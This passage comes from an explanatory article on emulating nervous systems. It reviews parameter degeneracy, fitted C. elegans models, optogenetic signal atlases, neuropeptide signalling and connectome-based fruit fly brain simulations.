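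Model circuits can have very different parameter values even when their activity matches closely. The 2026 paper *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* collected simpler model circuits with 15 parameters each. The circuits all started and stopped their bursts in the same order, yet seven of the parameters ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values.

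Marder (2018) reports in a lecture abstract, *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, that many important parameters also differ two- to sixfold between real crabs. All the animals cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but extreme changes make their rhythms crash, which reveals the underlying differences.

Because of degeneracy, many settings produce a healthy rhythm, and it is reasonable to use any of them to model a typical crab under ordinary conditions. But a copy of a particular crab should also fail when that crab fails, so producing a healthy rhythm is not enough. The same applies to a copy of a particular person.

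Stiefel and Brooks (2019), in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, use the crab circuit and C. elegans to argue that large brain simulations lack constraints on their parameters. Biologists understand both systems thoroughly but not completely, and Stiefel and Brooks attribute the gaps mainly to parameters that vary and change. If they are right, one set of careful measurements would not be enough, because the values would differ in another animal and perhaps in the same animal later.

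### How many neurons a modeller has to record

Knowing the wiring reduces the ambiguity, but not always by enough. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this with pairs of artificial networks, each made up of a teacher and a student. The teacher stands in for the real brain. The student has the same connections but does not start with the teacher's single-neuron properties, such as how strongly each cell responds to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest.

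In the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran reports that the connectome often leaves the dynamics undetermined, even for networks that perform a specific task. Recording a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. According to *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025), the minimum number of recorded neurons depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns needed to describe what the neurons do. If the activity of 300 neurons is a mixture of five independent patterns, its dimensionality is five. A model without the connectome could not predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

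This is one of the more encouraging results for emulating large brains, because recording a sample of the neurons might be enough. Two of the teachers used real wiring, one from a movement circuit in the fly larva and the other from the circuit behind the adult fly's sense of direction. But the teachers were models, and the student used the right kind of equation. The unknowns were properties of single neurons, whereas a worm modeller must also find the signs and weights of the connections. The predictions were "well above chance", which is a much weaker standard than fidelity. Describing an animal's activity may also take more patterns across its whole life than during one task, so a sample large enough for crawling could be too small for the rest of its behaviour.

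Warrington, Spencer and Wood (2019), in *The Virtual Patch Clamp*, tried something similar with a simulated worm that had all 302 neurons and a body. They generated artificial calcium recordings from 49 neurons, the number that biologists had identified in an earlier experiment. They ran 1,000 copies of the simulation, with a little random noise in each, and repeatedly kept the copies that best explained the recordings. The surviving copies closely reproduced the body's shape and the voltages of neurons outside the 49. However, the same simulator had produced the recordings, so its equations and parameters were already correct. To test whether the method could estimate unknown parameters, the team used a simpler stand-in for the neural simulator.

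### A model of 15 neurons that fits real recordings

Fitting has worked on real recordings for a small part of the worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) modelled 15 neurons that help determine whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. Another 137 neurons feed into these 15, and the recordings covered 112 of them. Morrison and Young used the recorded activity of these 112 neurons as input to the model instead of simulating them.

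The model tracks each neuron's calcium level, x_i, and not its voltage:

τ dx_i/dt = f_i(x_i) + β Σ_j W_ij (x_j − x_i) + Σ_j A_ij max(0, x_j)

The function f_i gives each cell a tendency to stay in either a low or a high state. W_ij is the relative strength of a gap junction, which Morrison and Young took from the connectome. A_ij is the strength of a synapse, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Morrison and Young set A_ij to zero wherever the connectome shows no synapse and found the remaining values by linear regression. Regression is possible because the recordings supply every x, so each unknown A_ij multiplies a known quantity. They fitted 22 recordings separately and averaged the results into one general set of values. They chose τ so that the model switched between states at about the speed of real worms.

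With input from a real recording, the 15 model neurons switched irregularly between forward and backward states, much as the recorded neurons did. Both the model and recorded neurons stayed in each state for an average of 12 to 20 seconds. Input from one worm produced the short runs and frequent reversals of a worm dwelling in one place, while input from another produced longer runs, as in roaming. Removing the synapses left the forward neurons synchronised but unable to switch clearly, and removing the gap junctions had the opposite effect.

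Morrison and Young also tested the model against experiments that they had not used to fit it:

- Deleting the AIB neurons lengthened forward runs, as it does in worms, but did not make reversals rarer, as an experiment had found.
- Imitating a heat shock made reversals more common, but the effect ended with the stimulus, whereas in worms it lasts longer.
- Stimulating forward neurons always inhibited the backward ones, whereas in measurements from living worms the effect was sometimes excitatory.

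They suggest that the last mismatch arises because the model omits the real neurons' influence on one another through cells outside the group of 15.

This is progress, because the connectome, the recordings and one simple equation yield signs and weights that reproduce the worm's decisions fairly well. But the model needs recordings of 112 neurons to predict 15. The choice of 15 was partly practical, since Morrison and Young left out two types of neuron with strong links to movement, PVC and DVA, because they were missing from the recordings. An emulation would have to generate the activity of the other neurons itself, so its errors would feed back into its input.

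### Stimulating and recording every neuron

One proposed remedy is the plan, mentioned earlier, to disturb the neurons of living worms systematically. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, argue that inferring the interactions from behaviour, or even from ongoing neural activity, is "essentially impossible" because of degeneracy. Their plan has six main steps:

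1. Fine channels of liquid carry paralysed adult worms under a microscope, ten at a time.
2. The microscope images all their neurons at least ten times a second.
3. The coloured labels of NeuroPAL identify each neuron, so that researchers can combine data from thousands of worms.
4. A flash of light activates a few neurons in each worm. Genetic engineering gives every neuron a 1 in 150 chance of making the light-sensitive protein, so most worms have one to three such neurons.
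5. Machine learning finds a function for each neuron that converts the activity of the other cells into its output.
6. Modellers join the functions to a simulated body and environment, and check the result against freely moving worms.

One set-up running continuously could process about 50,000 worms a year, which Haspel and colleagues consider enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. In a simplified calculation, they estimate that the fitting would need about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. The paper converts this to 250 days, but it is 250 hours. They warn that this estimate is very uncertain, and it is far below their overall figure of thousands of hours.

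They also tested a simulated network of 100 neurons. Recording for longer improved the predictions somewhat, but artificially disturbing the neurons during the recording improved them greatly. Degeneracy would lead us to expect this, since a disturbance can reveal differences between settings that look alike when the network is left alone.

The plan covers single neurons more thoroughly than combinations. With 50,000 worms and a 1 in 150 chance per neuron, the light would activate any given neuron in about 330 worms, but any given pair together in only about two. One set-up would take nearly 70 years on average to produce a single worm in which the light activated a given set of three neurons. More set-ups would help, but the fitted functions would still have to predict most combinations without direct measurements.

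Combining data across worms is another weak point. The 2025 paper *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity in C. elegans* notes that every worm has its own neural dynamics and that a worm can learn within a minute-long trial. Averaging over many worms and trials would miss both. Haspel and colleagues plan to measure this variation and simulate a population of differing worms, which would capture the range without copying any individual. They leave learning out of their minimum goals because its timescale is too long for the experiments. Some neurons may also respond differently in a paralysed worm than in a crawling one, because a paralysed worm does not feel itself moving.

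The plan does not scale to human brains. *From connectome to effectome* found that estimating every causal connection in the fly brain by stimulation was infeasible unless researchers used the wiring diagram as a starting guess. Haspel and colleagues' calculations suggest that stimulation could not determine the behaviour of a neuron in the human cortex, which has about 10,000 inputs. They hope instead to learn from the worm how to predict a neuron's behaviour from a connectome that also records the neuron's molecules, because researchers can make such maps of much larger brains.

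### Reading a synapse's properties from its molecules

Expansion microscopy can show some of the receptors and other molecules that electron microscopy misses. Researchers swell preserved tissue so that finer detail is visible under a light microscope, and label chosen molecules with dyes or antibodies. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, proposes starting with C. elegans by stimulating and recording a living worm's neurons, then preserving the same worm and mapping its wiring and molecules. Current data sets come from different worms, which makes it hard to link a synapse's molecules to its effect. The essay suggests testing the resulting model by removing an ion channel from it and comparing the outcome with a worm genetically edited to lack the same channel.

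*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more general version of the 2023 plan for the worm. Konrad Kording, Gal Haspel and Edward Boyden worked on both. The paper proposes a "compiler", a machine-learning system that would take a detailed image of neural tissue and produce the parameters for a simulation. To train it, researchers would disturb a cell or synapse with light or drugs, record its electrical response, and then image its structure and molecules. After enough examples, the system would predict the response from the image alone. It would give a range of likely values for each parameter, because synapses that look similar can behave differently.

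If the compiler worked, researchers would need electrical recordings only from a representative sample of synapses and cells, and could then apply the compiler to a whole brain that they had only imaged. This is the idea's main attraction, because imaging of preserved tissue is improving much faster than electrical recording. The amount of data from electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years. By the paper's rough estimates, expansion microscopy delivered about 100 times as much image data per dollar in 2024 as in 2015. Kording and colleagues think the sample would have to cover hundreds of types of synapse, each under several kinds of disturbance.

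They propose testing the system on experiments kept out of its training. It would have to predict the size and timing of a synapse's response, then how a whole cell reacts when a drug alters its channels, and then how a circuit's activity changes when researchers stimulate it.

Kording and colleagues list many objections to their own proposal. The right molecules may be present but not work at full strength, because cells can switch proteins on and off with small chemical changes. Current antibodies may not detect some of these changes, and others may disappear after death. A synapse's effect also depends on recent activity and the surrounding chemistry, which a single image cannot show directly. Nobody knows whether small errors in millions of parameters would cancel out or build up. Structure may also be a good guide only in stereotyped circuits and a poor one in the mammalian cortex, where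 cells vary more.

The last objection is the most serious for emulating people, because researchers would need a compiler most for the cortex and would find it hardest to check there. A person whose brain exists only as a scan would have left no recordings of most cells to check it against.

Marder objects more broadly to simulations built from the bottom up, arguing in Nautilus' *The big problem with big science ventures* that the data will always be incomplete, so modellers will have to "make up" many details. She expects the resulting model to be as complex as the brain, "but wrong", and to teach nobody anything. Someone who wants a trustworthy copy of a person could do without understanding how the brain works, but would still need the copy to be accurate. The compiler is an attempt to replace made-up values with predicted ones, and its usefulness depends on how accurate the predictions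 are.

Kording and colleagues suggest the retina as a first test, because its inputs and outputs are easy to measure and its cell types are well known. They write that if the method fails even there, "the program fails". Another test, in C. elegans, would show whether adding molecular data to the known wiring improves predictions for a whole animal. The paired data needed to train the system did not exist when the paper appeared in March 2026.

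## Chemical signals that the wiring diagram does not show

The voltage equation for a worm neuron adds up currents only from cells that share a synapse or gap junction with it. But neurons also influence cells they have no synapse with, by releasing molecules that drift through the fluid between cells, which is called extrasynaptic signalling. A simulation with the correct weight and sign for every synapse would still miss these signals, because the connectome has no entry for pairs of cells connected only in this way.

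### How a signal reaches a cell without a synapse

Many of these molecules are neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Others are monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin. A neuropeptide reaches its target in six steps:

1. The sending neuron makes a long precursor protein, and enzymes cut it into one or more active peptides.
2. The cell packs the peptides into dense-core vesicles, small membrane bags separate from those that hold ordinary neurotransmitters at a synapse.
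3. When the neuron is active, some of these vesicles fuse with the cell's outer membrane, often away from any synapse, and spill their contents. In worms, a protein called UNC-31 helps them fuse.
4. The peptide diffuses in all directions.
5. It binds to cells that have a matching receptor and has no effect on the rest.
6. The receptor starts chemical reactions inside the cell, which can open or close ion channels or change how much neurotransmitter the cell releases.

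The time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance. A peptide that diffuses 10 micrometres in a fifth of a second would take 5 seconds to diffuse 50 micrometres and more than two days to diffuse a centimetre. *A gene expression atlas of a juvenile nervous system*, a study of young worm larvae, assumes a range of about 50 micrometres, enough for a signal to cross the head.

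There is good evidence that worm peptides travel beyond neighbouring cells. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, examined 23 receptors that each respond to a single peptide. They found 21 of them on at least one neuron that does not touch any cell making the peptide. For example, only the ASG neurons make the peptide CAPA-1. Their axons lie in one of the four layers of the worm's main nerve bundle, but neurons in all four layers have the CAPA-1 receptor.

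A neuromodulator is a molecule that changes how a cell responds to its other inputs. Suppose neuron A has identical excitatory synapses onto B and C, with 10 pS open on each, and both cells have a 10 pS leak and rest at −35 mV. Both settle at −17.5 mV. Then a peptide that only C has a receptor for opens channels that add 80 pS to C's leak. C now settles at −31.5 mV, only 3.5 mV above rest, so A drives B but has little effect on C. A peptide that acted only on B would do the reverse. The same three cells and two synapses therefore form different circuits depending on which peptide is present.

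*Dynamic functional connectivity in the static connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Flavell and Gordus, 2022) reviews evidence that neuromodulators control how strongly the worm's neurons influence one another, and that they act over long timescales. For instance, serotonin promotes dwelling in one place, and the neuropeptide PDF promotes roaming. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that the activity of some neurons reflects different aspects of behaviour in different states.

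### Switching on one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton ran the most direct test of whether the worm's wiring predicts its activity, reported in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons contained a light-sensitive protein, a calcium sensor and the coloured labels of NeuroPAL. They immobilised each worm under a microscope but kept it awake. Every 30 seconds a laser switched on one neuron, usually chosen at random, with a pulse of up to half a second. The microscope imaged the other neurons in the head twice a second.

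The team recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. The recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs, or 66% of the possible pairs, counting A to B and B to A separately. The team measured some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times.

To decide whether one neuron affected another, the researchers compared the second neuron's activity after each pulse with recordings made without stimulation. By this test, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, were "functionally connected". A separate test identified pairs that were "functionally non-connected", and many pairs met neither criterion. Neurons with a direct synapse or gap junction were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons further apart in the wiring. Yet a large fraction of directly wired pairs were functionally non-connected.

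These results can't be compared directly with synapse counts. If neuron A excites B and B excites C, switching on A may produce a response in C even though no synapse joins them. Randi and colleagues therefore used the voltage model of Kunert and colleagues to simulate signals along every wired route. They took the connection weights from contact counts and the signs from gene expression, then injected current into each model neuron in turn and recorded the peak response in all the others.

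### How well the wiring predicted the responses

The model had some success. Pairs for which it predicted a large response did tend to respond more strongly in real worms. But it did badly at predicting the size of the responses across all pairs, with an R² below zero. The usual definition is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a measured response, ŷ is the prediction for that pair, and ȳ is the average of all the measured responses. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and guessing the average every time gives 0. A negative value means that the predictions were worse than guessing the average. This was possible because Randi and colleagues converted model voltages into fluorescence by multiplying them all by one best-fitting number, without adding a constant.

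Suppose three pairs have measured responses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the model predicts voltages of 0, 0 and 1. The best multiplier is 0.4, which gives predictions of 0, 0 and 0.4. The squared errors add up to 0.13, against 0.02 for guessing the average for every pair, so R² is −5.5. The model still identified the strongest response. A negative R² therefore shows that this model cannot predict response sizes, but the wiring may still contain useful information about them.

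Randi and colleagues then let the weights and signs vary to fit the measurements, without allowing new connections, and agreement improved but remained poor. One difficulty is that a neuron can send two kinds of signal to the same partner. AFD, a temperature-sensing neuron, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the neurotransmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases peptides. *Caenorhabditis elegans in neuroscience*, a 2026 review, says that neurons generally release ordinary neurotransmitters together with several neuropeptides.

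The measured responses also predicted spontaneous activity. For each pair of neurons, the team calculated a function that converts the first neuron's activity into the second's, then used these functions to simulate which neurons would be active together. Synapse counts alone poorly predicted recordings of unstimulated worms, the voltage model did somewhat better, and the simulation from measured responses did best. The comparison favoured that simulation because its measurements, like the recordings, came from immobilised worms. It also did much better when the team drove it through six neurons chosen because they gave the best match.

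### Worms with one chemical route blocked

If the voltage model failed mainly because it leaves out chemical signals, it should do much better on worms that lack those signals. Randi and colleagues tested this with 18 worms missing most of the gene *unc-31*. Without the protein it encodes, dense-core vesicles release far less of their peptides and monoamines, but ordinary synaptic release continues. The team used shorter pulses of light on these worms so that the stimulated neurons would respond about as strongly as in worms with the gene intact.

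The wiring did predict the mutants' responses better, but agreement was still poor. So signals from dense-core vesicles account for some of the mismatch, but probably not most of it. This estimate is rough, partly because averages from 18 worms are noisier than averages from 113, which may have hidden some of the improvement. The mutants had also lacked the protein all their lives, so their nervous systems may have compensated. And the mutation doesn't block all extrasynaptic signals, since ordinary neurotransmitters can also act outside synapses.

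The evidence is much stronger for individual neurons. RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that activating it would have no effect on the sensory neurons URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them pass through two or three connections and depend on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

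Randi and colleagues also searched for pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants. They found 53, about 4% of the functional connections, and most of these pairs have a matching peptide and receptor. They regard 53 as a minimum, because the search would miss neurons that communicate through both wires and peptides. Signals between the neurons in these pairs were about as fast as other signals in the atlas, and some took less than a second. A modeller therefore cannot treat every peptide as a slow background influence that hardly changes during a simulation.

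### A fitted model that uses only the wiring

A later model from the same laboratory makes the wiring look much more useful. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, posted in November 2024, describes a network with connections only where the worm has synapses. The team fitted the strengths of these connections to recordings from some worms, then predicted the responses of the others. The correlation between the predicted and measured responses was 92% of the correlation between the average responses of two groups of worms.

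The team also tested a version of the model with its connections shuffled. It did much worse, so the benefit came from the worm's actual wiring and not just from having few connections. Adding connections beyond the connectome did not improve the predictions. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, said in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

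The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because the voltage model used guessed parameter values, whereas the later model learned its values from the responses of living worms. Randi and colleagues had also fitted weights without much success, but they made simplifying assumptions. They also scored the result against perfect agreement rather than against what was reproducible. Together with the *unc-31* comparison, this suggests that wrong parameter values explain more of the original mismatch than missing peptides do.

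But a fitted network can also reproduce the effect of a peptide signal without including the peptide. If RID affects URX through a peptide, the fitting procedure can produce the same response by strengthening a chain of synapses between them. The model would then predict the response correctly but through the wrong mechanism, which is acceptable in a simulation but not in an emulation. Killing the neurons in the middle of the chain would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would block a signal carried by the synapses but not a peptide that travels directly from RID to URX. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, suggested testing the model on a well-understood part of the worm, such as its sensory system. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, told The Transmitter that extrasynaptic signals may be very important for particular connections, and that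 differences between animals may lead researchers to underestimate them.

In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, compared the overall organisation of the two networks by sorting the same 188 neurons into groups, first by wiring and then by measured signals. The wiring gave 20 groups and the signals gave six. Only the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, formed nearly the same group in both. The most highly connected neurons also differed, except for the AVE pair, which helps drive backward crawling.

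Signals that pass through several synapses would make the two networks differ even if every signal followed the wires, so this difference is weaker evidence for chemical signalling than it might seem. Neurons that the team measured more often also tended to have more functional connections (a correlation of 0.71), although Dvali and colleagues argue that this does not explain which neurons were most connected.

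### How much the limits of the experiment could explain

The worms were immobilised and not fully healthy. Even before the team immobilised them, worms of this strain crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second after treatment with the drug that switches on the light-sensitive protein, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Scholz, Linder and colleagues, in *Reading the mind of the worm*, recorded the same worm moving freely and held still, and found large differences in activity across its brain. Some synapses may have an effect only while a worm is crawling, so immobility could explain why many of the wired pairs did not respond. Immobility poorly explains the responses to RID, because they depended on *unc-31* in worms that were all immobilised.

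Calcium imaging could explain part of the negative R². The model predicted voltages, but the experiments measured changes in fluorescence, which need not be proportional to voltage, so a model that got every voltage right could still have scored badly. The sensor also misses weak responses, and it shows inhibition only in neurons that were already active. Only 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, compared with an earlier estimate of about 20% of the worm's synapses. None of these limitations would make a strong response appear in a neuron that had not responded.

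The strict statistics help explain why only 6% of pairs qualified as functionally connected, but not the R², which Randi and colleagues calculated from all the pairs. They also make the silent synapses less surprising, because the test for non-connection allows an effect of up to 1.2 standard deviations of a neuron's normal fluctuations. A weak but working synapse could therefore be classed as silent.

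Responses also varied in size, timing and even sign, between worms and between repeated trials. This variation limits how well any model can predict the average, particularly for pairs measured only once or twice. But the fitted model came close to that limit, so variation cannot be the main reason the voltage model did worse than guessing the average.

### Mapping the peptide network

In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) used gene expression data to map the worm's likely monoamine links and some of its peptide links. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues (2023) produced a much fuller draft map of the peptide links. From a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations, they kept 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes that worked at realistic concentrations. They linked two neurons if one makes the peptide, the other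 has its receptor, and the two are close enough.

The peptide network is far denser than the wiring. It has between 34% and 44% of all possible links, depending on how far peptides are assumed to travel, compared with 2.5% for synapses. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses but many peptide links. The neuron types AVD and PQR can communicate through 18 different combinations of peptide and receptor.

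The draft map of possible peptide links shows only which neurons could communicate. Just 6% of the head neuron pairs in the signal atlas passed the test for a response of any kind, so most of the possible links either do little within 30 seconds in a motionless worm or act too weakly or irregularly to detect. Signals measured in the pharynx also suggest that the draft does not show which links are active. In the draft, each type of pharyngeal neuron receives at least 90% of its incoming links from outside the pharynx, yet the measured signals still set these neurons apart as a group. The draft is also incomplete, because its 92 matches between peptides and receptors cover only 51 of the worm's about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors.

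No whole-worm simulation with a body appears to include this network yet. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that models of all species still largely omit neuromodulation. *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) adds peptide and monoamine links to the wiring of 281 worm neurons, but it treats each neuron as a two-state switch and does not simulate voltages or behaviour. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, simulated the voltages of 279 neurons using only synapses and gap junctions.

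A whole-worm model with peptides would need to specify how much peptide a neuron releases, how long it lasts, and what its receptor does to the receiving cell. Nobody has measured these quantities for most links. Leifer's laboratory plans to stimulate a neuron and then follow the peptides with optical sensors. Modellers may not be able to use measurements from related animals, because *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* reports differences in signalling even between worm species that have the same kinds of neurons.

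It is not clear how far these results apply to larger brains. Randi and colleagues suggest that fast peptide signalling may suit the worm well because it is so small, and that distance may make such signals slower, weaker or more local in mammals. Still, most or all neurons in the mouse cortex make several peptides and have several kinds of peptide receptor. In humans, drugs that block the receptors for one neuropeptide, orexin, treat insomnia, so an emulated person built from synapses alone would lack a signal that helps keep people awake.

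## What fruit fly models get right from wiring alone

Modellers have predicted parts of the fruit fly's behaviour with much less fitting than worm models have needed, even though the fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as C. elegans and its neurons also release peptides that no wiring diagram shows. One reason is that most fly neurons fire spikes, so the leaky integrate-and-fire model describes them better than it describes worm neurons. Modellers can also more easily guess from a fly neuron's software-predicted transmitter whether it excites or inhibits other neurons, because in flies acetylcholine usually excites while GABA and glutamate usually inhibit.

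Mineault points out that connectomes also look similar from fly to fly, and that wiring drives much of what a fly's circuits do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Biologists already know what many types of fly neuron do, because they can switch on a single type with optogenetics and watch the fly. A modeller can stimulate the same type in a simulation and compare the results. A model may also get one behaviour right while getting most of the brain wrong. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analyses the wiring mathematically and suggests that the fly brain works largely as small, independent groups of neurons, so stimulating one group has little effect on the others.

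### A brain model with one free number

Most recent simulations of the whole fly brain build on a model by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It has 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same constants. The voltage V_i of neuron i follows

τ_m dV_i/dt = −(V_i − V_rest) + g_i

τ_s dg_i/dt = −g_i

where g_i is the input from other neurons. When neuron j fires, g_i jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 mV times the number of synapses from j to i. The jump is positive if j excites and negative if it inhibits. V_rest is −52 mV, the threshold is −45 mV, τ_m is 20 milliseconds and τ_s is 5 milliseconds.

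Because g_i fades quickly, the voltage rises by at most about 16% of the jump. A single spike arriving through ten synapses raises the voltage by about 0.4 mV, but a neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make the neuron fire, so most neurons in the model fire only when many inputs arrive close together.

Shiu and colleagues took every constant except the 0.275 mV from earlier recordings and models. They chose that value so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Every neuron in the model stays silent until the modeller stimulates some of them.

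The largest test covered 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region. The model predicted that stimulating 11 of them would activate MN9, and ten of those 11 made living flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types predicted to do nothing, four caused extension. The model's predictions were therefore correct for 95% of the types, but always predicting "no extension" would have been correct for 87%, because only 14 types caused extension. It is more impressive that the model identified ten of those 14 with only one false alarm.

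Biologists had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding except when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments confirmed both parts of this prediction. The model also correctly predicted activity in a separate circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae when they are touched. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses. From these counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it, but the model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, because in the model three inhibitory neurons cancel the effect of the second. Recordings from living flies confirmed this difference in activation.

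Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of their model's predictions, and 91% were correct, or 84% without the test of 106 neuron types. Accuracy was still 85 to 88% when they changed the strength per synapse, 0.275 mV, by 30% in either direction and adjusted the stimulation to compensate. Changing whether synapses excite or inhibit mattered more. When the model treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the test of 106 types rose from 1% to 16%.

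The model's errors are also informative. Stimulating the neuron type Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, possibly because Phantom inhibits a neuron that was inhibiting others. The model cannot reproduce this effect because the neuron Phantom would inhibit is already silent in the model. The model's prediction was also wrong for Usnea, a neuron type that seems to need neuropeptides to function. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

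As a control, they also shuffled the connection strengths. Sugar activated MN9 in all the simulations with the real wiring but in only one of 100 shuffled ones. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) explains how such comparisons can be biased. Modellers often adjust unknown values until the real wiring works, then give the shuffled networks the same values. Here the 0.275 mV had been chosen to make sugar activate MN9 in the real network, and some shuffled networks might have responded at a different value. The control still shows that the strengths matter, but the gap between 100% and 1% probably exaggerates how much.

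The contrast between the fly model's 91% and the worm model's negative R² is also smaller than it seems, because the fly model's test was easier. Randi and colleagues scored their worm model on the sizes of thousands of responses, whereas the fly model mostly had to predict whether a response would occur at all, in circuits that biologists had already studied closely.

### Finding the missing values by training on a task

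Some fly circuits depend on exact timing, which a model cannot capture if it uses the same constants for every neuron. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) therefore learned the constants by training the network. They modelled 64 types of neuron in the motion-detecting part of the visual system, using the known connections and their signs. Because the fly's eye has a repeating structure, they could assume that all neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and that every synapse between two given types has the same strength. This left 734 unknown parameters for a network of 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections.

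Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network, each from a different starting point, to work out how objects were moving in clips from an animated film. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, so they could test the network against such recordings. They then compared the ten best copies with results from 26 experimental studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each cell type responds more to light or to dark for all 32 types for which biologists knew the answer. They also predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons, the fly's well-known motion detectors, respond to movement in particular directions.

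The team then removed parts of the method to see which were necessary. With the real wiring and signs but random values for the unknown parameters, the network still predicted whether cells preferred light or dark. It predicted direction preferences poorly, which depend on small differences in delay. Without the correct signs, it failed to predict light and dark preferences too. So wiring and signs were enough to predict light and dark preferences, but predicting direction preferences also required training on a suitable task.

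Even the full recipe did not always reproduce the real mechanism. For one type of T4 cell, which responds to upward motion in real flies, some of the 50 copies preferred upward motion, some downward, and others neither. These groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so task performance barely distinguished the correct version from the wrong ones. The same degeneracy makes worm models hard to fit. In this case, recording from one or two cell types in a living fly would have ruled out the wrong versions.

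Sparse wiring makes the problem easier, because each missing connection is one fewer value to find. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied the wiring of each network, trained the copy on the same task and compared the activity of matching neurons. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% existed. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases. But the method requires modellers to know what a circuit is for, and nobody can write down a training task for most of the human cortex.

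### An untrained brain and nerve cord in a simulated body

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reuses the constants of Shiu and colleagues, including the 0.275 mV, without changes. It applies them to the female brain and nerve cord mapped in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which runs from sensory neurons to leg motor neurons. The network has 172,433 units, including 6,404 non-neuronal cells that almost never fire.

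Before putting the network in a body, the team stimulated 15 pathways with known effects in real flies. They wrote down the criteria for passing in advance. A pathway had to activate its target, fail to do so in a rewired network, and meet a criterion based on the animal's behaviour. The rewired network kept each neuron's sign and number of connections but changed its partners. Seven of the 15 pathways passed.

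| Neurons stimulated | Effect in the fly | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar taste, proboscis | Extends the proboscis | Passed |
| Bitter taste | Suppresses extension | Passed |
| LPLC2 (detects approaching objects) | Escape take-off | Passed |
| LPLC2 and LC4 together | Escape take-off | Passed |
| DNg12 | Grooming with the front legs | Passed |
| DNa02 | Turning | Passed, but would turn the body the wrong way |
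| PFL3 | Steering | Passed, but would turn the body the wrong way |
| Giant fibre | Activates the jump muscle | Only with an added gap junction |
| DNa01 | Turning | Only with background activity, and only from the left |
| DNp09 | Walking forwards | Only with background activity, and with the opposite effect |
| MDN | Walking backwards | Activates leg neurons, but the model cannot show direction |
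| LC4 alone | Escape take-off | No response at the planned level of stimulation |
| Sugar taste, legs | Extends the proboscis | No response |
| LC16 | Retreat | No response |
| LC10a | Courtship | Responds equally in the rewired network |

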